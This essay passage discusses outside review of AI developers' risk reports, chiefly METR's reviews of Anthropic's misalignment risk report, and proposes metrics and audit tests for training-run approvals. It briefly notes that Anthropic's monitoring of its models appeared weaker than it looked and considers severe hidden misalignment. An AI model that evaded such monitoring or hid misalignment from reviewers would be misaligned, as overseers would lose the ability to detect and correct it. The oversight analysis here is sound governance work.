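METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August report show how much an outside review depends on the reviewers' access. The first, in October, was *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied only on the internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk from its models low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public also suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

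That finding should worry anyone about to approve the next training run. If a model is safe mainly because it can't do much, a more capable successor may not be safe.

METR had much more internal data for its November review, in which it questioned whether Anthropic's models were still below the early warning threshold for automated research. In both reviews, the reviewers accepted Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was low but disputed part of the reasoning. An internal review team could have raised the same objections, but the public might never have heard them.

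Anthropic kept some control over what METR could publish. It had the right to veto or redact the October review, though it removed nothing and METR didn't change its conclusions. Anthropic did redact parts of the November assessment of its research speed, but METR was free to disclose this and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Readers can't check the missing evidence, but they know it exists. Every outside reviewer should have the right to disclose that evidence was redacted.

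Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Its willingness to publish unwelcome findings is decent evidence that these ties haven't silenced it, but doesn't address Anthropic's power to revoke its authority. Dario Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but banks have no such power over their supervisors.

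Outsiders also need claims they can test. Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or disprove. Anthropic's August report partly meets this need with eight numbered claims about misalignment. One is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". A critic can dispute that claim directly, but without a probability it is hard to know what evidence would refute it. The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, which might catch mistakes but is hardly independent.

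### Measuring a review

A company could publish five figures about its reviews each year, or at least give them to its auditor.

| Measure | Why it is useful | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts compared with results | Every later decision depends on the forecast | Very wide ranges are almost always right |
| Share of runs changed or delayed | It shows whether reviews affect what the company does | Teams may put in weak points for the reviewers to fix |
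| Time between approval and launch | Nobody can build a missing protection overnight | After a long gap, the plan may have changed |
| Conditions met on time | An approval with conditions is only as good as the conditions | Reviewers may set conditions that are already met |
| Dissent recorded and answered | Staff often see a problem before the reviewers do | Silence may mean fear, and an answer may avoid the point |

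For the first measure, the company should also report how wide its ranges were, and include its practice forecasts for small runs.

The measures are most useful in combination. Suppose a company approves ten runs in a year, meets every condition on time and records no dissent, but an auditor finds that the average approval came two days before launch. That late, the reviewers could realistically attach only conditions that the team had already met, so the company's record is less impressive than it looks.

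If the security work for the example run is late but the run stops at 6.7×10^25 FLOP as agreed, the review has worked even though the project is delayed. The company should therefore report how many conditions were met late and, separately, how many runs continued past the agreed stopping point anyway.

### When nobody ever refuses

A review can work without ever refusing a run, because teams learn what the reviewers will ask and prepare for it. The example run's engineers might first plan to train without a data filter, hear that the reviewers would object, and add one before submitting the plan. The reviewers then approve it without changes, although the review has already made the run safer.

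When every plan is approved, the reviewers may not be checking properly, or teams may be fixing or dropping bad plans before submission. An auditor can investigate by comparing each team's first draft with the plan it submitted, and by asking about plans that the team dropped. Suppose one first draft in ten has a fault serious enough to justify refusal. The chance that 20 drafts contain no such fault is 12%, so if all 20 were approved without a change at any stage, the reviewers probably missed something.

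The auditor can also test the reviewers directly, as inspectors test airport security by trying to smuggle fake weapons through it. The auditor could give the reviewers a real file with an alteration, such as security results from a different data centre, because everyone would notice an invented frontier run. In the earlier example, three independent reviewers with vetoes stopped 94% of dangerous plans, while a single reviewer stopped 60%. At those rates, the group would catch all of five altered files 73% of the time, and the single reviewer only 8%.

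A company can make this easier to judge by writing down, before each review, which results would lead it to refuse approval. OpenAI published no such standard for the run it held back in August 2026.
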